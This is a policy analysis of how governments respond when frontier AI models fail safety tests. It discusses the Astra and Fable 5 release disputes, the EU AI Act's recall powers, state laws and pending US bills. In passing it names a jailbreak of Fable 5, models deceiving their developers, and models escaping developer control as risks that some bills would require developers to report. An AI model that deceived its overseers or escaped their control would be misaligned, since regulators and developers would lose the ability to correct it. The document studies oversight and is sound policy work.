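The dates alone do not show whether the government reviewed Astra. If the partners' access began on 3 September, the full 30 days the executive order allows would have started on 4 August, the day White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. OpenAI would have had to hand the model over almost immediately. It could also have given the government access earlier, under its existing agreement with CAISI, or for less than 30 days.

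The NSA decides which models are covered frontier models, so OpenAI's rating does not make Astra one either. Astra probably meets the NSA's threshold, given that it later solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range in every attempt.

An outsider would need answers to four questions to know how the framework worked in this case:

1. Did the NSA designate Astra as a covered frontier model?
2. How long did American testers have it, and were its safeguards on or off?
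3. Did officials ask OpenAI to change the model or limit its release?
4. Did anyone in the government approve the launch, and could that person have stopped it?

These questions can't be answered from the release dates and OpenAI's rating. A lack of announcements wouldn't mean that no review took place, since the results can stay private.

The same questions apply to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came after Astra. Google DeepMind has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May, so officials could have examined the model before its launch, but the agreement does not show whether they did or what they found.

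Conner says it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. UK AISI's published results show that at least one foreign government has tested Astra.

The government's decisions on Fable 5 and Astra are hard to compare because it did not publish its reasons. In June it restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, revealed only capabilities that weaker models also had. In September it let Astra go ahead, although Astra's own developer considered the model critically dangerous in cyber work. Both decisions could be right if Astra had better safeguards, or if officials had learned in the meantime that a narrow jailbreak is not an emergency. The government could equally have applied two different standards.

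### Whether this is licensing

The order signed on 2 June rules out mandatory licensing under the new framework. Two think tanks, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argue that the government has introduced it anyway. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

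Under a licensing system, a developer normally needs permission, officials can refuse it, and going ahead without it carries a penalty. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had all three features, so it was licensing in law for those two models, as far as foreign users were concerned. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing in practice, because OpenAI waited for approval but any penalty for ignoring the government was only implied. The release dates of Astra and Argon are not enough to show whether either model was licensed in law or in practice.

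Officials themselves have sometimes used the language of licensing. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

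The administration regards the voluntary framework as the normal route and export controls as a backup. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation meant more national security. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. His answer fairly describes an emergency power, and is also close to what the critics mean by licensing in practice.

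There is a reasonable case for leaving officials some discretion. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak within three days of the launch, and a public consultation would have taken months. Publishing the evidence immediately might have taught others how to do the jailbreak. A rule written in advance may also fail to cover the next danger. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

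But the case is strongest on the first day, because once a model is offline, officials have time to write down what they found, show the developer the evidence and say what would end the restriction. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked for much of this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, what the criteria were for restoring access, and who would decide.

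A company trying to get its model approved could not be sure whose approval mattered. Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent received Amazon's warning, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026).

The critics are right that developers faced something like a licence in June, but two cases a fortnight apart do not prove that the system is settled. If a developer openly declined a government request and released its model without punishment, that would be good evidence against the critics' view. Another export order would support it, as would a series of launches in which developers waited for government approval.

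### What the missing rule cost

A clear rule might also have blocked Fable 5, so the lack of one did not cause every loss in June. The avoidable losses came from the lack of warning, the breadth of the order and the uncertainty that followed.

Anthropic lost its best public product for 19 days and returned it with a filter that blocks more legitimate work. The company was also preparing to go public, and investors now had to consider that the government might switch off its models again. Anthropic ended the dispute by building a classifier. If it had known beforehand what kind of jailbreak officials would not tolerate, it might have built one before the launch or while the model stayed online. But according to Sacks, Anthropic had the chance to fix the problem before the order and refused, so it may share the blame for the shutdown.

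Customers were not involved in the dispute and got no warning. Axios reported that developers found automated tasks frozen halfway through and that companies rushed to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts offered little help because they cover outages of a few hours or the permanent loss of a service, and the 18-day outage fell between the two.

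The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access, and those that Lutnick exempted first went without it for about two weeks. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that an order meant to stop attackers therefore hurt defenders. The order also initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that some of those employees might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

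OpenAI's direct loss was smaller, at 13 days of general sales. Its users waited just as long, and the company still had no published standard to follow when preparing its next model.

The sudden ban on foreign use also undermined the government's own programme to persuade other countries to buy American AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the ban showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk, according to a Lawfare article, which predicts that the lost trust will be difficult to repair. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems around an American model now has to consider whether it could lose access in an afternoon.

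## Laws and bills that state what follows a failed test

European Union officials can legally require a developer to restrict or recall a model they consider too dangerous. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models, but these mostly hold a developer to its own safety plan. Congress has not passed a law on the subject, though its members have written several bills that would let the government stop a release.

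These laws and bills are easiest to compare on four points: who judges the risk, whether they cover biology, what must happen after an adverse finding, and what the penalty is for not complying.

### The European Union's power to restrict or recall

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a class that roughly matches frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties also cover open models, which the unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out.

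Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check that its developer is obeying the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A panel of scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model it thinks is dangerous.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer do any of the following:

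1. Comply with duties that it has neglected.
2. Reduce the risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
3. Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The condition about serious concern applies only to the second measure. The article's literal wording would let the Commission have a model recalled without evaluating it first, as long as the recall was necessary and appropriate. Judges would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a repair, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

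Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request for these measures or refuses to give evaluators access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer sees the Commission's preliminary findings and can respond before any fine, whereas Anthropic had no such hearing before the American export-control order. The developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

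The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, for example by limiting the model's help with advanced virology to vetted scientists, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

The main weakness is that a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so an evaluation may begin months after the model's public release. The Commission could then have a closed model withdrawn, but it would be too late to withdraw an open one.

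The Act is also vague about what counts as a "serious and substantiated" concern. If evaluators concluded that there was a one-in-five chance that a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Article 93 would not settle whether that qualified. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how much evidence it will require.

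### The Code of Practice, where the developer decides

The three articles don't mention biology, although the Act's preamble lists chemical and biological risks. The details are in the July 2025 Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its duties under the Act.

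The Code comes close to a complete rule about failed tests. A developer must define in advance what level of each risk it will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. It must then compare the model with those criteria, and may proceed with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks before going further.

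However, the developer makes this finding itself and also chooses the criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same pattern, with risk tiers for all four dangers and a section on the "systemic risk acceptance determination". A company could set its tiers high enough for its next model to pass.

The quality of the developer's plan therefore matters a good deal. METR (2025) published an example plan, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter, with gaps for developers to fill in. METR said it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and that the example might not fully comply with the rules. A developer could complete every section of such a plan and still release a dangerous model.

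The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if it doubts the developer's conclusion. The Code gives the developer a clear instruction to stop, and the Act lets officials overrule a developer that did not stop when it should have. None of the American laws includes both provisions.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. The plan must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and how the results affect its decision to release a model. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

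California's law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Suppose two companies each find that their new model doubles the rate at which novices complete a set of laboratory tasks. The first company promised in its plan not to release such a model without filters on biological questions, while the second promised that senior executives would review the results. If both release their models without filters, California can penalise the first for breaking its promise, but the second has kept its promise if its executives reviewed the results.

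A law of this kind gives companies a reason to write vague plans. Publishing the plans gives them a reason to be specific, since customers, journalists and other governments can see which companies promise little. But a company can rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient. METR found that the safety policies of 12 developers include procedures for updating the policy. California requires a company to publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. That requirement would expose a change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, but not prevent it.

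The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators did not know enough to write a stricter rule. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of entrenching ineffective policies by legislating too early and of leaving people exposed by waiting too long. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues expect this to produce evidence for better laws, and they think SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. This defence is reasonable for 2025, but it weakens each year as developers publish more about what their models can do.

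New York's legislature came closer to a ban on deployment when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

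Illinois's law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of developers' compliance beginning in 2028, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a compliance audit does not determine whether the test was good enough or the result acceptable.

In the summer of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that no American law or proposal then required a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". At least one newer federal proposal would require this.

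### The 2024 bill and its power to prohibit

The most detailed American rule for failed tests is in an expired bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, days before the session ended, and Congress never voted on it. Its full text is still useful to anyone drafting a rule.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry and hacking. Many biological design tools need far less computing power than that, so the office would not have covered most of these tools.

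A release would have gone through these steps:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results with a notice that it plans to release the model.
3. The head of the office, an under secretary, may open a review, which has to end within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not reduced the risks enough, the under secretary may prohibit the release. The developer has to hear of the decision within five days of the review's end and receive an explanation.
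5. The developer can improve the model and ask for a second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each takes up to 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office, five times what CAISI receives in a year, and required staff with expertise in biotechnology as well as cybersecurity.

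The bill also addressed the problem of a rising baseline well. Its evaluation would have compared what a person could do with a new model to what the same person could do without access to any covered frontier model.

The bill had two weaknesses. A developer that lost its first review, failed a second and then appealed might have waited more than nine months, by which time its model might no longer have been a frontier model. The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait for the review. It banned the release only of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, so a company could have given notice and released its model the next day. The Secretary could have closed this gap with regulations on timing, but it would have been better to close it in the bill itself.

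### Who could stop a release under the current bills

The current bills differ on who would stop a dangerous model, and some would do little to stop one. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Energy Department would run the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a partly classified programme that would have to begin within 90 days. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and examine risks such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and weaponisation by foreign adversaries, which presumably includes biological weapons.

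A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway. The ban covers only untested models, so a developer whose model did badly on the test could still release it unless Congress passed another law. The bill would give the government better information than today's voluntary agreements do, but would not specify how the government should act on it.

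The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, also concentrates on information. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft. De Mooy says its main elements are transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. None of these stops a release unless another clause gives someone the power to act on the results. The draft had not become a formal bill by July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

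That same month Obernolte and Trahan produced the FRONTIER Act, which does include a government power to halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to Kyler's *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each violation would cost up to $1 million per day.

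The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One way to cause such harm is to help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but the help counts only if it "is not publicly available". If anyone can already download a model that explains a difficult step in growing a virus, a developer could argue that its own model's explanation does not count. This problem comes with the added-risk standard, and the 2024 bill avoided it.

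A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, finds another imbalance in the bill. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model and a model's deception of its developer, even if nobody was harmed. But the government could act only on large events, so officials might receive a series of worrying reports about one company but be able to do little until the danger became catastrophic.

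Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) relay a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill would not set binding federal safety standards.

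Two proposals from around the start of December go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create an open licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would at least know that they needed permission and whom to ask, unlike under the informal system of June 2026.

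The other is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when a model's unintended actions harmed third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, and it answers ARI's objection most clearly.

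The bill's drawback is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about a year. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so for the first 18 months the government could stop a model without having a standard to judge it by. Officials were in a similar position with Fable 5, but under the bill they would have clear legal authority.

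The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is designed for emergencies. It would require developers to build an effective way to shut down their most advanced systems. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a temporary slowdown or a termination if a model threatened catastrophic harm. The order would not require a prior test. The power would be useful against an AI agent that was already attacking computers, but it would not stop copies of an open model on other people's machines. It would also be poorly suited to a bad result on a biology test, where the usual remedy is a better filter or access for fewer users.

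### A judge instead of a minister

Most of these bills leave the final decision to a cabinet department or an agency, but Anthropic has proposed giving it to a court. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico account of 16 October 2026 about a draft the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine each developer periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, which no other part of the government could do.

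The grounds are narrow because the model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

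Court review would protect developers from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. The Commerce Secretary would have had to show a judge the evidence about Fable 5 and explain why the jailbreak was so dangerous. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections to accompany any power to restrict a model, including disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

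The word "imminent" is a problem for biology, however, because someone who gets help from a model may need months to obtain materials, learn the methods and recover from failures. A judge could accept that the model made an attack more likely and still find that no attack was imminent. The standard suits hacking better, because an attacker can use a working exploit the same day. Anthropic also has an interest in a standard that is hard to meet, though that is not a reason to reject judicial review.

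These proposals all give little guidance on how likely a catastrophic harm has to be, so two officials could apply the same clause to the same model and reach opposite decisions. They are more specific about how much harm counts as catastrophic, and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion appear in SB 53, the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

### What could pass in the new Congress

All current bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier to the bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Lau and colleagues also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice.

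The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

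Senator Maria Cantwell may have more influence than the sponsors of the individual bills, because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could return as its chair. In October she published a framework under which NIST would write standards for catastrophic risks, including biological threats and AI agents that escape their test environments. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. This implies that a model that failed the audit would have to wait, but the published outline does not explicitly give anyone the power to delay its release.

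### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned plan from November 2026, would instead sort models into hazard levels and require a set of safeguards for each level. The Energy Department already does this for nuclear facilities, as does the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biological laboratories. A laboratory that handles a more dangerous pathogen needs stronger protections, such as better ventilation and tighter control of who enters. Officials do not have to decide case by case how much protection is enough.

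NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would check it against real incidents. The levels and a plan for putting them into practice would be due within six months.

Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. This should give a company more time to fix a problem than a review in the 30 days before launch. The examiners would consider only national security, so they could not interfere in business decisions or a model's answers about politics.

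The approach would help with biology because a bad test result would lead to a known list of safeguards instead of an argument about whether to ban the model. Developers could also look up the requirements for the next level before their models reached it. But the levels would be only as reliable as the tests used to assign them, and six months is very little time for agencies that have not agreed on how to measure biological uplift. The plan also does not specify whether a model would get one overall level or a separate level for each danger. Separate levels would be better, because a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at virology does not need strict controls on biology questions.

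The plan is weakest on what happens when a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Suppose examiners place a model at the second-highest hazard level and find that its safeguards match only the level below. The plan calls for strong safeguards, but it does not bar the developer from releasing the model, set a deadline for improvements or provide for a fine. Its penalties concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability. For a chatbot sold to the public, Congress would have to add a consequence. The power to prohibit in the 2024 bill would be suitable. It depends on whether the developer has reduced the risk enough, and that test could refer to the safeguards for the model's hazard level.

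### The regimes side by side

The table leaves out the Great American AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the Cantwell framework, which so far are less specific on several of the four questions.

| Regime and status | Who judges the risk | Is biology covered? | What follows an adverse finding | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, as a systemic risk | The Commission may require repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
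| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | Yes, by name | The developer may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable | The AI Act's fines, if the developer neglects its duties under the Act |
| California, New York and Illinois (passed, with different starting dates) | The developer, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, under California's definition of catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
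| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (defunct) | An under secretary of commerce | Yes, by name | The under secretary may prohibit release | Up to ten years in prison, and fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not passed) | Energy Department | Presumably, as weaponisation | Nothing automatic, since only untested models are barred | Fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing an untested model |
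| FRONTIER Act (under revision) | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Yes, in the July text | The government may halt deployment | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators and the Secretary of Commerce | Depends on the standards officials write | The Secretary may block release | Liability for harm to third parties |
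| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Department of Homeland Security | Yes, if the harm would be catastrophic | The department may order a slowdown or termination | A shutdown mechanism that developers must build |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes, by name | The judge may suspend the model | A court order |
| Hazard-level plan (proposal) | Federal examiners inside companies | Yes, as a weapon of mass destruction | Safeguards must match the hazard level, with no stated bar on release | Civil liability, for defence AI only |

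## Writing the rule for what happens after a failed test

Most of these laws and bills focus on one strong response, such as a ban, but models fail tests in different ways. A filter that users can get round by rewording a request needs repair, while a model that no filter makes safe may have to stay off the market. A usable rule gives officials several responses, the legal power to use each one, and a procedure for choosing among them.

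### Six responses, from a warning to a recall

The mildest response is to notify the developer, which is enough when the fault is small and the developer is willing to fix it. Officials need only permission to share what they found, and Executive Order 14409 lets them share cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate". Notification fails if the developer disagrees, or if officials keep so much secret that the developer's engineers can't find the fault. Testers will know it has failed if they get the same dangerous answer from the released version.

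Repair and retest suits a fault in the safeguards. The developer can agree to it, or a law can make release conditional on it. The main danger is that engineers train a filter on the testers' prompts, so that it blocks those and little else. People who have never seen the original prompts should therefore do the retest. If the filter blocks all 60 of their attempts, the 95% interval for the true share of attempts that get through still extends to about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 attempts, all blocked. A filter can also block too much, including legitimate requests from vaccine researchers.

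Staged release makes sense when the danger grows with the number of users, or when early users can make good use of the extra time. Developers can do it voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but officials need a law to impose it. A staged release fails if a partner lets others use the model, or if officials choose partners for political reasons. It can also become permanent, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this danger in the American order. Warning signs include accounts shared outside the partner organisations, applicants rejected without reasons, and a public release date that keeps getting pushed back.

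Officials should delay a release only when someone has a specific task to finish, such as a retest or urgent repairs to power companies' software. Without a law, they need the developer's consent, and a delay costs the developer money. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, argues in notes quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn their best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay uses up a quarter of it. A delay is failing when officials extend it without new evidence or finished work.

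A ban on release is for a model whose risk remains unacceptable after repairs and restrictions, and it needs a clear statute. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. A ban also leaves the model inside the company, where employees can misuse it and thieves can steal it. Officials may not discover that the ban has failed until someone steals the model, it causes an accident inside the company, or a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

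Withdrawal is for dangers discovered after release. The European Commission has explicit power to order it, while the US government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5. It works only for closed models. It also cuts off hospitals and banks along with attackers, so a withdrawal order should exempt defenders or give them time to switch. A withdrawal has failed if other companies still have copies of the model on their servers, and it has done avoidable damage if customers' systems freeze.

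### Powers other than export controls

The government is a large customer, so it can use its contracts to influence developers. Agencies could buy a company's frontier models only if the company submits each new one for testing and waits for the decision. They could write this condition into ordinary contracts without a new statute, but a company could escape it by giving up federal sales.

Procurement rules can also keep an open model off government systems after its release. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would ban Chinese open models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A ban like this protects agencies from a faulty or hostile model, but not from an attacker who uses it.

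Governments use contracts more legitimately when they set standing conditions than when they threaten to withdraw a contract during a dispute. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that in February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. A court later found the Pentagon's measures against the company unlawful.

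During the same dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it contains several different powers:

1. The government can demand information. President Biden used this power to require developers to report on their training and red-team results.
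2. It can move to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells.
3. It can make companies accept contracts, and can "allocate" goods and services on conditions that the president considers necessary for national defence.

The power to demand information is probably the most useful after a failed test, because officials could obtain results that a developer had kept private. The allocation power is broader but largely untested. A president might claim that it lets him send a model to selected partners first, but a court might rule that a power to distribute scarce goods does not include a power to keep a product off the market.

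It is also doubtful that the Act lets the government order a repair. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's model and might have demanded that the company retrain it. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks more like a new product than an existing one, and the Act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand products a company doesn't make. A developer could raise the same objection to an order to retrain its model to refuse dangerous virology questions.

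Officials would also have to check that the powers are still in force, because the extension that Rozenshtein describes ran only through September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that projects were still receiving money under the Act in October, but that does not show that Congress renewed the powers of compulsion.

Bullock and colleagues also consider the International Emergency Economic Powers Act promising. It lets the president restrict transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency, so it might apply to a foreign developer or customer. But it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from selling to Americans.

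A new statute would be more reliable than any of these. In September, senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models.

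### What free-speech law allows

A developer might argue that a ban on releasing its model violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before anyone has heard it.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed a licence under arms-export law to publish it. A district court accepted that his software was speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling as not extending this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. Weights resemble object code in that respect. But the Supreme Court never heard the case, so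 the government can't depend on this distinction.

Mark and Scher expect that an approval system with enough procedural safeguards would survive even if a court treated a release as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short, fixed time, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a judge. A testing rule with these safeguards would be much easier to defend than an open-ended hold with no appeal.

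The policy analyst Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government able to stop a release can demand concessions on other subjects. He notes that China began by requiring companies to register their algorithms, but its regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. An American rule could reduce this danger by listing the risks that justify a restriction, such as help with biological weapons, and forbidding officials to impose conditions on political content.

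### Who decides, and by when

Testers should report what they find, and one named official should decide what to do. The Commerce Secretary is a natural choice in the United States, because several bills give that office the power to stop a release. But the Secretary also promotes American industry, and the president can fire the Secretary at will, so the developer needs a way to appeal the decision to someone independent.

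Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension, and would consider chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. A developer could generally deploy its model only after following the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

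Allowing release by default when officials miss their deadline prevents them from blocking a model by doing nothing. But a developer could benefit from answering their questions slowly, and officials who had found something alarming could lose their chance to act because they needed another week. The opposite default, no release without a decision, would let an understaffed agency delay the whole industry.

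A better default would depend on what testers have found by the deadline. If they have not warned of a danger, the developer may release the model. If they have warned of one in writing, the release waits for a short, fixed period, then goes ahead unless the deciding official confirms the danger. The clock should stop whenever the developer owes the testers access or documents. This would allow a quick release in most cases without forcing officials to ignore a late warning.

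The FRONTIER Act has a suitable timetable for the period after an alarm. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and that order would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding.

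These orders are less suitable for biology because they require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the US Congress text of the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Like Anthropic's draft bill, they might not cover a weapon that takes months to make. A testing rule could keep the FRONTIER Act's timetable but allow an order whenever a model crosses the public line that ministers or legislators set beforehand.

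### Reasons, appeals and the end of a restriction

Each order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state its basis, what it restricts and what would end it. For a biological finding, officials could put the dangerous details in a classified annex for the developer's cleared staff. The public version would still name the model, the type of danger and the expiry date.

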